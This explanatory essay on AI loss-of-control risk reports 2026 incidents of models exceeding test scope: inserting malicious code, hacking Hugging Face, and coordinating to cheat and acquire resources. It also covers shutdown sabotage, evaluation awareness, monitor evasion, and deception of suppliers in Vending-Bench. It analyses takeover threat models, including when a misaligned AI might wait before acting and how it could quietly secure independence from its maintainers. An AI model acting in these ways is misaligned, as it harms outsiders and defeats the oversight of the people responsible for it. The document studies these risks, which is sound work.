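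UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a security puzzle that required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that UK AISI reviewed 122 runs by seven models and also found unsanctioned behaviour by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol.

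Anthropic found four more incidents of its own. In each, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems during a security test. The testers had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected it. These incidents are weaker evidence about the models' tendencies, because a model that attacks what it takes to be a practice target is following instructions.

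*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for other incidents. Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access and found nothing else as serious. The resulting rate of four in 481 million is not directly comparable with nine in 43, because most of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access and so gave the model little chance to do this kind of harm. The transcripts also came largely from tests and training rather than from customers, and the search relied on one Claude model to recognise misbehaviour by another.

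Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had already described both faults in its system cards, the documents it publishes about each model's abilities and behaviour. The willingness to do harm is a modest version of what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. The models did harmful things in pursuit of a small assigned goal, but showed no sign of seeking power for anything larger.

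OpenAI's case went further. One of its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July, and on 18 August OpenAI said it would slow development while it overhauled its research and training systems, X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking a year since the book of that name, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) describe groups of OpenAI's agents that coordinated over the summer to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. They are campaigners who expect superhuman AI to kill everyone, and that view informs their account. If the account is right, AI agents have already shown some of the coordination that Karnofsky had to assume, though they used it to cheat on tasks rather than to overthrow anyone.

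### Hiding intentions

A model that hid its intentions perfectly would leave nothing to measure, so researchers have to study models that hide them imperfectly. The UK AISI incident led to a disagreement about how to interpret such evidence. Both Anthropic and UK AISI found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, and newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about why the newer models did better. Those models may have been better trained, or they may have recognised that they were being tested. Both explanations fit the results, but they lead to opposite conclusions about how the models would behave in use.

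*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), a September essay written in a personal capacity, says there is no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made a model safer or taught it to do well on the tests.

Reading a model's written reasoning can reveal things its behaviour does not show, but it may also miss things. METR used this method in its assessment of the four companies. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the danger of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, it thought the model could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not make obvious. METR considered this unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were limited. It has since begun to measure how well monitors catch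 agents doing secret side tasks, and how well agents evade the monitors, using a prototype test.

### Resisting shutdown

Researchers disagree more about what shutdown experiments mean than about what happened in them. In 2025 Palisade Research gave models a series of simple problems and warned them partway through that their computer was about to shut down. Some models interfered with the shutdown and kept working.

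Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, objected in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* that the models had received conflicting orders, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they made it clear that the shutdown took priority, the models complied. On this view, the models in the original experiment had guessed wrongly about what their users wanted most.

Palisade then ran more versions of the experiment. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) reports that several leading models still sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism when instructed not to interfere with it, in some cases in up to 97% of runs. Confusion about the instructions can't easily explain all of this sabotage. The sabotage also doesn't show that the models wished to survive, since they had a task to finish and shutdown would have prevented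 that.

The distinction may not matter much for loss of control, because the instrumental argument requires only a goal that shutdown would interrupt, not a fear of death. A more serious limitation is that the models in these experiments defeated software within their reach, which is much easier than stopping an engineer who can cut the power to a building. Nearly all of this evidence also concerns models that had been given a task, so it reveals little about how models behave without one.

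### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic combines such evidence to assess how dangerous its models are. The analysis of misalignment focuses on Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called "Model 2". Anthropic argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that their known faults should do little harm. It thinks they are "very unlikely" to have a severe hidden misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere, and that its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if they did.

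Four weaker arguments support the "very unlikely" judgement. Anthropic says its experience with earlier models and its alignment tests each make hidden misalignment unlikely. It says its experiments with deliberately bad training and its examination of the training the models actually received each make it "somewhat unlikely". These arguments reinforce one another only to the extent that they are independent, and a model that behaved well whenever it suspected a test could undermine more than one of them. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation that its models may be aware of evaluations more often than it believes.

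METR reviewed this argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, and that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, rather than on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The version they read contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

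The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, without the wider access that Anthropic has since promised to independent evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text, but it removed nothing. The reviewers say they didn't change any of their conclusions in response to its comments.

An assurance based on a model's limited abilities needs regular renewal. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would have grown about two and a half times between mid-July and early December. METR's review of Opus 4 a year earlier also found the risk low, partly because of the model's limited capabilities, so the same reason has since been used for much stronger models.

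In November METR reviewed another part of the report, on the automation of AI research, this time with extensive access to private data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR also estimated that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at the company, according to Newsroom America.

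### What warning indicators would track

The Institute for Security and Technology's warning levels depend on a list of behaviours to watch for. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues took the method from intelligence agencies, which use it to track threats before they arrive. They use "indicator" for a behaviour that would in theory signal loss of control, and "indication" for documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred.

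One proposal lists seven indicators. Three concern concealment and influence: scheming (the covert pursuit of misaligned goals), deception, and the manipulation of vulnerable users or human operators. Two others are self-preserving behaviour, in which a system tries to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement, and unauthorised resource acquisition, in which it tries to obtain access, permissions or human help beyond what it is allowed. The last two are sources of bad behaviour. In goal misgeneralisation, a system competently pursues an objective that worked in training but goes wrong in new situations. Drift is the gradual loss of good behaviour over successive deployments.

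Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say that each of the seven has appeared in experiments, academic research or deployed products, but that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control does not yet exist. Both can be true because a model can show a warning sign, such as lying to a user, while its operator can still switch it off.

The incidents of summer 2026 are hard to place on the scale. The Mythos 5 runs took place in an evaluation, which suggests level 1, but they affected outsiders. Measurable harm, strategic concealment or three indicators in a single case would each suggest level 4, so two analysts could rate the same event three levels apart.

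The list also tracks behaviour much more closely than ability. No indicator corresponds to a longer time horizon or a higher score on a replication test, so users would also need results like METR's and UK AISI's to judge whether a scheming model could carry out its plans. None of the seven indicators covers how far an AI system still depends on people for electricity, repairs and new chips.

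## Whether an AI could afford to outlast the people who maintain it

An AI system that needs people for its electricity, repairs and new chips has a practical reason to keep them alive, even if its goals have nothing to do with their welfare. If it killed them before it could replace their work, it would destroy itself. This dependence argument is a reason to doubt that a system would kill its operators as soon as they could no longer stop it, but it does not show that people would stay in control.

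AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, makes this argument in *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI means "transformative AI"). The post responds to a line in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), which compares losing a conflict with a powerful AI system to a world in which "everybody on the face of the Earth suddenly falls over dead". AI Impacts accepts that people could lose like this, but argues that the AI system wouldn't have won, because both sides can lose a conflict.

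People run the power grid that data centres depend on, and people make the new parts when old ones break. AI Impacts estimates that an AI chip lasts about five to seven years. Replacing it takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with steps spread around the world and only a few key companies at each. Much of the knowledge is tacit, so experienced workers pass it on through apprenticeship, and other organisations have found it hard to copy. An AI system that killed the people who do this work would lose the grid, the supply chain and the knowledge at once, and could not achieve any goal that took longer than its hardware would last.

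### Practising, persuading and preparing

A very capable system might work out how to do everything itself, but AI Impacts argues that it couldn't be confident of this without trying, so it would be risking its future on untested skills. Robots with hands as good as human ones would reduce the risk but not remove it, since most people have such hands and still find it hard to learn a trade.

The system could practise first, but people might notice. AI Impacts thinks it is much easier to tell whether an AI system is manufacturing semiconductors or running its own grid than whether it is lying about its goals. The system could instead persuade or force skilled workers to carry on until it had learned their jobs. But it would need the cooperation of all the relevant people, who live in many countries, and AI Impacts expects this to be much harder than winning over a small, selected group.

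Readers of the post raised two objections that are harder to answer. The first is that Yudkowsky's example assumes a system competent enough to kill everyone in an instant, and such a system would probably have foreseen the problem and secured its independence beforehand. This is a fair reading of the example, but it leaves open how long the preparations would take and whether people would notice them.

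Another reader complained that AI Impacts had never tried to solve the problem from the AI system's side, and so had missed "obvious partial mitigations". The reader suggested imagining a person with about as much influence as companies might realistically give AI systems in the next decade or two, such as the chief financial officer of a medium-sized technology company, and asking how that person could make it easier for an AI system to keep running without people. A finance chief could plausibly approve a large stock of spare parts, or a data centre with its own power plant, without anyone finding it strange.

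Measures like these give a system more time but don't make it independent. That time may be what it needs most, because a system with several years of spare parts could spend those years learning to make more. The dependence argument therefore applies much more strongly to a system that acts without preparation than to one that has quietly prepared.

Waiting also carries a risk for the AI system, because people might discover and correct it in the meantime. Suppose, for illustration, that a system has a 30% chance of keeping itself running if it acts today and a 90% chance if it waits three years without being corrected. Waiting is the better choice if the chance of correction in those three years is below two-thirds, since 0.9 × (1 − 2/3) = 0.3. A system whose developer is about to retrain it has almost nothing to gain by waiting, so its dependence on people for maintenance protects them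 least when they are about to correct it.

### RAND's four requirements

Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, studied whether an AI system could use nuclear war, disease or climate change to cause human extinction. Vermeer (2025), the physical scientist who proposed the project, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They defined extinction as the death of every person, so the collapse of civilisation didn't count, and they didn't consider whether an AI system would try to cause it.

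They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war, and they couldn't rule it out through disease. They did find that people could in principle heat the planet enough to make it uninhabitable, but they were unsure what part AI would play in this. Vermeer's overall verdict is that extinction would be very hard for an AI system to bring about, though not impossible, and that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. The system would need four things:

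1. The objective of causing human extinction.
2. Control over the physical systems that create the threat.
3. A way to keep running once nobody was left to maintain it.
4. Enough skill at persuasion or deception to get people's help and stay undetected until it succeeded.

The team concluded that the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build a system with all of them, perhaps unintentionally.

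The third requirement is that the AI system keep acting against survivors long after most of its maintainers have died. A disaster that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer says a few thousand could eventually revive the species. By then, the infrastructure that AI depends on today would "almost certainly shut down", according to a passage from RAND's report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

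AI Impacts argues that a system would choose not to kill its maintainers because it has plans for the future. On RAND's analysis, even a system with no such plans, and no concern for its own survival, would probably stop working before it had killed everyone.

### Control first, independence later

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, replied that RAND had chosen the wrong threshold. People who seize power by force usually show enough strength to end resistance, and seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. The Observatory gave the example of the Netherlands, a country of nine million that surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. An AI system that had gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time. The Observatory also asked why an advanced system would limit itself to the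 three dangers RAND had chosen.

RAND deliberately restricted its question to extinction, so the reply is partly a case for asking a different question. It also only postpones the third requirement. An AI system that took over but spared the population would keep the workforce it still depended on. Until it could manage without those people, though, they could strike, sabotage equipment or cut its power.

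*AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, describes this order of events in detail. In the worse of its two endings, December 2027 is probably the last month when people have any plausible chance of controlling their future. By then a misaligned AI system called Agent-5 advises senior American officials. It could perhaps seize power openly, but people could probably still "pull the plug", so it works through the existing political system. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in a note that Agent-5 cares much more about reliability than speed. People still have greater physical capabilities and could stop it or set it back for a long time, whereas waiting a few years would reduce what it could eventually reach in space by only a tiny fraction.

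In 2028, the United States and China each set up special economic zones for new factories, which AI systems centrally plan. Workers who have lost their jobs to AI move there for high pay. Agent-5 guides them through every detail of construction, using phones and augmented-reality glasses. This is AI-directed labour, physical work done by people who follow an AI system's instructions. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month, but the robot economy still relies on goods from the human economy.

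During 2029, people realise that they are obsolete. The American and Chinese systems have meanwhile agreed on a joint successor, which kills people in mid-2030 because they are in the way of its expansion. This happens about two and a half years after people lose control. For much of that period, most people live in great comfort, and they trust the system more with each week that passes without treachery.

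Kokotajlo told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that such an industry might begin with owners converting car factories to make robots, which AI systems would then control. As an intermediate step, AI systems might coach unskilled people through construction tasks by phone.

In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, Alexey Turchin, who writes on existential risk, describes a scenario that assumes vastly superhuman AI and microscopic self-replicating robots are both impossible. An AI system first takes power in a single country, with human help, and rules through human puppets. It then builds robots that build more robots. Turchin guesses that this could take about a year, with chip factories as the main difficulty. The system moves against people everywhere only after that.

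Turchin's system is most vulnerable during the building stage. Unlike people, it needs constant electricity, so an enemy could attack it through the grid. Its robot industry must also grow to a size comparable to the whole world economy, at first in secret. Turchin admits that hiding it could be difficult, and a year seems very short for construction on that scale, even in the open.

In *AI 2027*, the AI systems don't need to build factories in secret, because governments and investors want the factories and pay for them. The scenario's weak point is that political leaders, armies and the public must all keep trusting the systems for years while those systems take over more and more of the economy. Neither scenario is evidence that its steps are feasible. *AI 2027* compares guessing such a system's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

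In both accounts, the AI system stops depending on people before it removes them, and Turchin explains why this order is necessary. An AI system wouldn't need robots to rule over people, or to kill everyone and itself. But to rule a world without people, it would need an industry that runs without them.

An AI system could take control without killing anyone. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* lists industrial expansion after a takeover as one of the main reasons people might die. Those deaths would be a side effect, and would probably come when the AI system had little use for human labour. The delay could also be much longer than in *AI 2027*. One reader of the AI Impacts post expected the cheapest and quickest path to self-sufficiency to involve keeping some people around, possibly for several human generations.

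### When people do the automating

An AI system might not need to plan its independence, because its owners could automate the work it depends on for commercial reasons. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Cotra expects this to happen soon after it becomes possible, because automation would make production faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay it within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI systems had the necessary abilities. If a supplier were slow to automate, an AI company could take over that part of the work. Earlier AI systems would also have automated much of the industry by the time a fully capable one arrived.

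People would notice an AI system practising how to run factories, but they would probably not object, because they would have asked for it. Companies would pay for the trials, tolerate the failures and keep whatever worked, so the system could have years of experience before it did anything its operators opposed. AI Impacts thought that asking an AI system to prove it could recreate itself would be obviously dangerous. Asking it to run one more stage of a chip factory looks like ordinary business, but enough of these requests could have the same result.

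In his discussion with Cotra, Lee predicted that companies would automate 95 to 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest, because that would be cheaper than building a robot that could do everything. A misaligned AI system would have a much stronger reason than a company to replace those last few workers, since they could shut it down. If Lee is right that commercial automation would stop short of this, the system would have to automate the remaining work deliberately, and unprofitable projects to replace a handful of people might look suspicious.

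### Disasters, and systems that don't plan ahead

If a plague unrelated to AI killed everyone, no AI system would have weighed the consequences beforehand, so dependence on people couldn't have prevented the deaths. Systems that had relied on people would still eventually fail unless they could improvise replacements for the lost work.

The argument also would not deter an AI system with no long-term goals. AI Impacts acknowledges this, but notes that such a system would also have less reason to kill anyone, since the usual argument that a system would seize resources depends on it having a use for them later. AI Impacts also points out that some people commit murder-suicide, so an intelligent being may destroy both others and itself.

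A more mundane possibility is a system that doesn't think ahead. One reader of the post described an outcome closer to a nuclear meltdown than to a nuclear war. An AI system plays the part of a villain and seizes a large share of the world's computing, communications and power, with dire consequences for people. Later it needs maintenance and tries to contact the engineers, but nobody is there to answer. The reader suspected that systems able to do this much harm but unable to protect their own interests might arrive sooner than ones that could plan a successful takeover.

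RAND found that extinction couldn't happen by accident, which is somewhat reassuring, but only about extinction. Far fewer deaths would stop the grid and the data centres. A careless system could therefore wreck civilisation and itself while many people survived, and it could not then go on to reshape the world.

A system may plan ahead even if its individual copies accept being switched off. In *AI 2027*, individual copies of Agent-5's predecessor don't care about shutdown because it happens routinely during their research. But the collective tries to preserve itself and expand its influence, much as a company outlives its employees. Dependence on the people who maintain it could deter such a collective from acting against them, even if none of its copies minded being lost.

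### How many people an AI population needs

If an AI system depends only partly on people, it matters a great deal how many it needs. Cotra would like someone to map the whole process of producing and running AI, list what people and machines do at each stage, and work out how many people could die today without affecting the AI systems. She guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain the current AI population. She doesn't offer a calculation, and Lee accepted the figure without testing it.

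Even 80 million people would be only about 1% of the world's population. If Cotra's guess is right, dependence gives an AI system a reason to protect a small minority and the people who feed, house and care for them. That second group could be large, and anyone mapping the dependence properly would have to decide whether to count it.

Cotra and Lee discussed how far the number of people needed might fall. Cotra said the danger depends heavily on whether an AI population needs a million people, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000. If it needed only thousands or hundreds, a small number of willing defectors or coerced workers could be enough to keep the machines running. AI Impacts' reply about persuasion would then be much weaker, because it relied on the difficulty of winning over a large workforce spread across the world. A few hundred workers in a guarded compound would also have much less power to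 refuse than tens of millions, who could hold a general strike that no AI system could easily break. Each of the few hundred would, however, be harder to replace.

Cotra could imagine millions of robots doing the physical work while only thousands of people handled the leftover tasks. Lee thought it would take far more people than that, because so many jobs that still need a person are scattered around the world. He estimated that it would take tens of millions of people even if AI made all the high-level decisions and they only followed directions through earpieces. He also argued that if the work ever needed only a thousand workers, an AI system could use robots that broke down every week and keep repairing or replacing them. If so, once the number of people needed reached the low thousands, it might soon fall to zero.

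In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes measuring dependence by output instead of headcount. She asks how far production in a sector would fall if every person stopped working. In every major sector the drop has always been 100%, since even the best combine harvester does nothing without people. She uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines alone could first produce anything, however slowly. At "parity", losing the AI systems would hurt output more than losing the people, and at "supremacy", removing the people would increase output.

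If chips wear out after five to seven years, between a seventh and a fifth of them need replacing every year. If the chip industry kept running after its workers had gone but made fewer than that, the AI population would shrink each year unless more efficient software made up the difference.

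## Supply, transport and repair without people

Even if a chip industry kept running after its workers had gone, something would still have to carry each new chip to the right rack and plug it in. A supply system without people has to detect that a part is needed, find a source, order the part, move it, unload it, install it and check that it works. It also has to recover when any of those steps fails. Software already does much of the work of detecting needs, finding sources and placing orders, but people still do most of the physical work and handle nearly all of the recovery from failures.

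### One failed power unit

A power supply unit in a data centre converts the building's electricity into the current that servers use. Engineers usually fit more units than a rack needs, so the servers keep running when one fails. But the rack has then lost its safety margin until somebody replaces the unit. This is how a replacement usually goes today:

| Step | Who or what usually does it |
|---|---|
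| Notice that the unit has stopped | Software |
| Work out whether the unit, a cable or the circuit is at fault | Software, with a person for unclear cases |
| Find a matching spare | Software |
| Order and pay for it | Software, often with a person's approval |
| Pick it from a warehouse shelf and pack it | Machines and people together |
| Load the truck | A person, often with a forklift |
| Drive to the data centre | A person, or software on a few routes |
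| Unload, and get through the gate | A person |
| Carry it to the right rack | A person |
| Pull out the old unit and slide in the new one | A person |
| Check that the new unit carries its load | Software |
| Dispose of the old unit | A person |

This is one of the easiest repairs in the building. The part is standard, one person can carry it, and manufacturers designed it to slide in and out while the servers run. A large grid transformer, by contrast, can weigh hundreds of tonnes and was probably built to order. Replacing one takes a heavy-haul crew, a route whose bridges can bear the load, a crane, specialists to fill it with oil and test it, and often a long wait for the factory to build it.

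Each row of the table also involves jobs that aren't listed. The truck needs fuel and tyres, and the warehouse needs working doors. Somebody has to maintain the forklift, and its spare parts arrive through a similar supply chain.

### The arithmetic of long chains

Suppose a replacement takes 30 steps, and each independently succeeds without help 99% of the time. All 30 steps would succeed in only about 74% of cases (0.99^30). If each step succeeded 95% of the time, that would fall to about 21%. For the whole chain to work 99% of the time, each step could fail only about once in 3,000 attempts.

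Those figures assume that failed steps are not retried. If the system detected every failure and could repeat the step once with the same chance of success, a step would fail permanently only once in 10,000 times, and the chain would succeed 99.7% of the time. If it detected only nine failures in ten, the chain would succeed about 97% of the time, and more than nine-tenths of the remaining failures would be ones it had missed. Detecting failures therefore helps more than making them slightly less frequent.

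Retrying helps less when failures share a cause. A flood can close the road, the warehouse and the charging station at the same time, so a truck that sets out again an hour later will still be blocked.

At present, when something goes wrong during a job, people do most of the work of recovering, though hardly anyone counts this as a step. For example, a driver who finds the gate locked phones someone. With the operators gone, a fault that only a person could clear would remain. If a system made 10,000 repairs a week and one in 1,000 ended in such a fault, it would lose ten machines a week until it learned to fix them.

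### Who still works at automated sites

Companies have automated large parts of this chain, mostly at sites they prepared for it. In spring 2025 the American company Aurora began hauling commercial freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the cab. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request, though the software still drove. People inspect and fuel such trucks at the depots, and generally load the trailers too.

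Chinese media reported in 2017 that nine workers could unload a ship at the automated container terminal in Qingdao, China, a job that had once needed 60. Cranes and driverless vehicles move the containers. At most automated ports, dockworkers still fasten and release the rods and locks that hold containers on the ship, and technicians deal with jams.

The mining company Rio Tinto runs driverless trucks and ore trains in Western Australia from a control centre in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. Crews at the mines still handle explosives, operate many of the diggers and service the trucks. Amazon announced its millionth warehouse robot in July 2025, when the whole company employed about 1.5 million people. Many of the robots carry shelves to a person, who picks out the item.

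A "lights-out" factory can run with nobody inside. FANUC, a Japanese company that uses robots to build robots, has been able to leave production unattended for up to 30 days. People then bring materials, take away finished goods and maintain the machines. In a discussion with Lee about self-sufficient AI, Cotra mentions similar work in almost fully automated factories, where someone still picks things up and puts them down.

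A port that cuts its workforce from 60 to nine saves most of its wage bill, and its owner may have little reason to cut further. An AI system without operators would also have to replace the last nine workers, whose jobs remain because they were the hardest to automate.

### Ordering and keeping track

Researchers have tested how well AI models handle the office work of a supply chain by putting them in charge of small businesses. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, which began in 2025, a version of Claude ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office. It was good at finding suppliers of unusual items but made too many mistakes to run the shop successfully.

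Newer models did better, according to Anthropic's account of phase two (2025). The agent received a tool for setting reminders and inventory software that always showed what it had paid for each item. Money-losing weeks largely disappeared. One of the most effective changes was a procedure that required the agent to research the price and delivery date before quoting them to a customer. The quoted prices became higher and the delivery times longer, but both were more realistic.

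The agent could not pay for anything itself, so a person checked its purchases. People also delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and got it out of trouble with customers. It was once ready to sign a contract to sell onions at a fixed future price, until an employee pointed out that American law has banned such contracts since 1958.

Andon Labs, which ran the shop with Anthropic, also built *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. The model searches for suppliers, negotiates by email and pays a daily fee of $2. The simulation tests recovery from setbacks more than most benchmarks do, because deliveries run late, suppliers try to cheat and trusted suppliers go out of business.

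OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished Vending-Bench 2 with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, roughly four times as much, according to Epoch AI's summary of the benchmark, *Vending-Bench 2*. The best score has risen by about $822 a month, and at that pace it would take nearly five years to reach the human estimate. That pace may not hold, though, and newer models don't always do better. In September, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, less than the older Opus 5, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

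The simulation makes the physical work easy. Goods are never damaged or misdelivered. They appear in the model's inventory when they arrive, and the model moves them into the machine by calling a software tool.

All three models in the September test deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had agreed, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments. This raised their profits in a game that scored each model only on its own bank balance. A supply chain run entirely by AI systems would rely on records of what had been shipped and received, and those records would be unreliable if the systems kept separate accounts and cheated each other. Systems working toward a common goal might have no reason to cheat, but the test didn't cover that case.

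### Shops in the real world

Andon Labs has since put AI agents in charge of a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. The café's agent, Mona, ran on Google's Gemini and started with a budget of $21,000. It arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. Within about a month of opening in mid-April, the café had taken $5,700 in sales and had spent more than $16,000, some of it on setup, according to the Associated Press, cited in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026).

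Mona's ordering mistakes matter more here than its losses. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a few workers. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can process at once. When an old order dropped out of the window, the model could no longer take it into account.

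Other mistakes came from not knowing what the café could use. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, relays Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

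Andon Labs later switched Mona to GPT-5.5. By the time Nextgov/FCW visited for *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026), Mona was checking stock down to the box, but most of the menu was unavailable. In November the café was still unprofitable. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days the cost of running the model matched or exceeded the café's revenue.

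Vendo, a temporary agent, had trouble with many jobs at once when about 25 journalists at Fortune asked it to buy supplies for a conference (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). It lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't. It then ordered everything the night before, and the goods barely arrived in time. Retrying can't fix a false record of a purchase, because the system won't retry an order it has marked as complete. Lukas Petersson, the head of Andon Labs, said the agent did well with a single task but got "a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred in parallel, and a national grid would produce far more than that.

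The newest models have also failed to make money without help. In a test that began on 30 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real online businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, a browser and email, and that Andon Labs allowed no human help. All 15 lost money. The results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* add up to 12 sales and about $2,700 in losses. Astra's five businesses lost the least, an average of $89 each, but sold nothing.

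A smaller company tried something similar with looser rules. According to Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), it gave seven models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had earned nothing. One had billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done, and almost all had opted to stay idle for most of the time.

These tests are good evidence that current models would struggle to pay for their own computing honestly, as a self-funding agent would have to. They are weaker evidence about a machine economy, which would have no customers to attract. A system could be bad at selling funeral programmes and still be good at keeping transformers in stock. Three or four days is also a short time to build up a business. Forgotten orders, false records and instructions that don't fit the building would still be problems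 in a machine economy. Better memory and stock-keeping software might fix the first two fairly soon, as they partly did in Project Vend. Fixing the third requires cameras and sensors at the site, or someone there to ask.

### AI agents that hire people

The agents in these experiments used people for physical work. Lichtenberg reports that when the café needed a barista, the lead agent posted the job, read the applications, interviewed applicants by phone and made the offer. Mona now sends the staff instructions over Slack, a workplace messaging service.

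In San Francisco, Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a three-year lease on a shop, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna hired staff but made scheduling mistakes and placed large orders that the shop didn't need. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes attendants greeting customers and restocking the shelves. Andon Labs formally employs the attendants and guarantees their pay, so their livelihoods don't depend on the agent's judgement.

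In August, Luna, an AI store manager, dismissed a human worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote and needed a reminder.

AI-directed labour worked in these small experiments, and finding willing people was not the difficult part. But the workers had ordinary jobs with legal protection and a human company behind them, so their willingness is little evidence that people would work for a system that had taken power.

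Besides following orders, the baristas told Mona that the café had no stove and that eggs explode. People with cameras and earpieces would give an AI system this kind of local knowledge as well as physical labor. Replacing them with robots would remove that knowledge, unless the robots or the system directing them could notice the same things.

Petersson estimated that AI could run a vending business without human managers now, a company like Walmart in about two years and health care in five. His own company's results since June make the two-year estimate look optimistic. Companies without human managers could also still employ people for physical work such as unloading trucks. Petersson said "There's no API for a coffee maker", meaning that software has no way to operate one directly.

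### The last 1% of each job

Lee, who expects companies to hire people for the last 1% or so of many jobs, thinks this leftover physical work will keep people necessary for a long time. His examples include unloading a self-driving truck, repairing a robot, replacing cable on a telephone pole and working in a crawl space. (His 1% is the part of a job that no machine can do. The 1% in the arithmetic above is how often a machine fails at something it usually can do.)

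Distance makes the problem worse. If an industry needs a resource from a mine in Chile, Lee says, somebody has to be at that mine, ready to do the job. An AI system couldn't gather all the necessary people in one town, because the work is spread across thousands of sites. The number of people needed depends on the number of sites as well as the hours of work, since even a site with ten minutes of human work a day needs somebody within reach.

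Lee also doubts that the gap will close on schedule. About ten years ago, he recalls, software from the driverless-taxi company Waymo handled 99% of situations correctly, but people found it very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%. Six years ago, it seemed to him that Starship's delivery robots, which carry lunches along pavements at four miles an hour, were about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but the robots aren't everywhere, and he suspects repairs and thin profits explain part of the delay.

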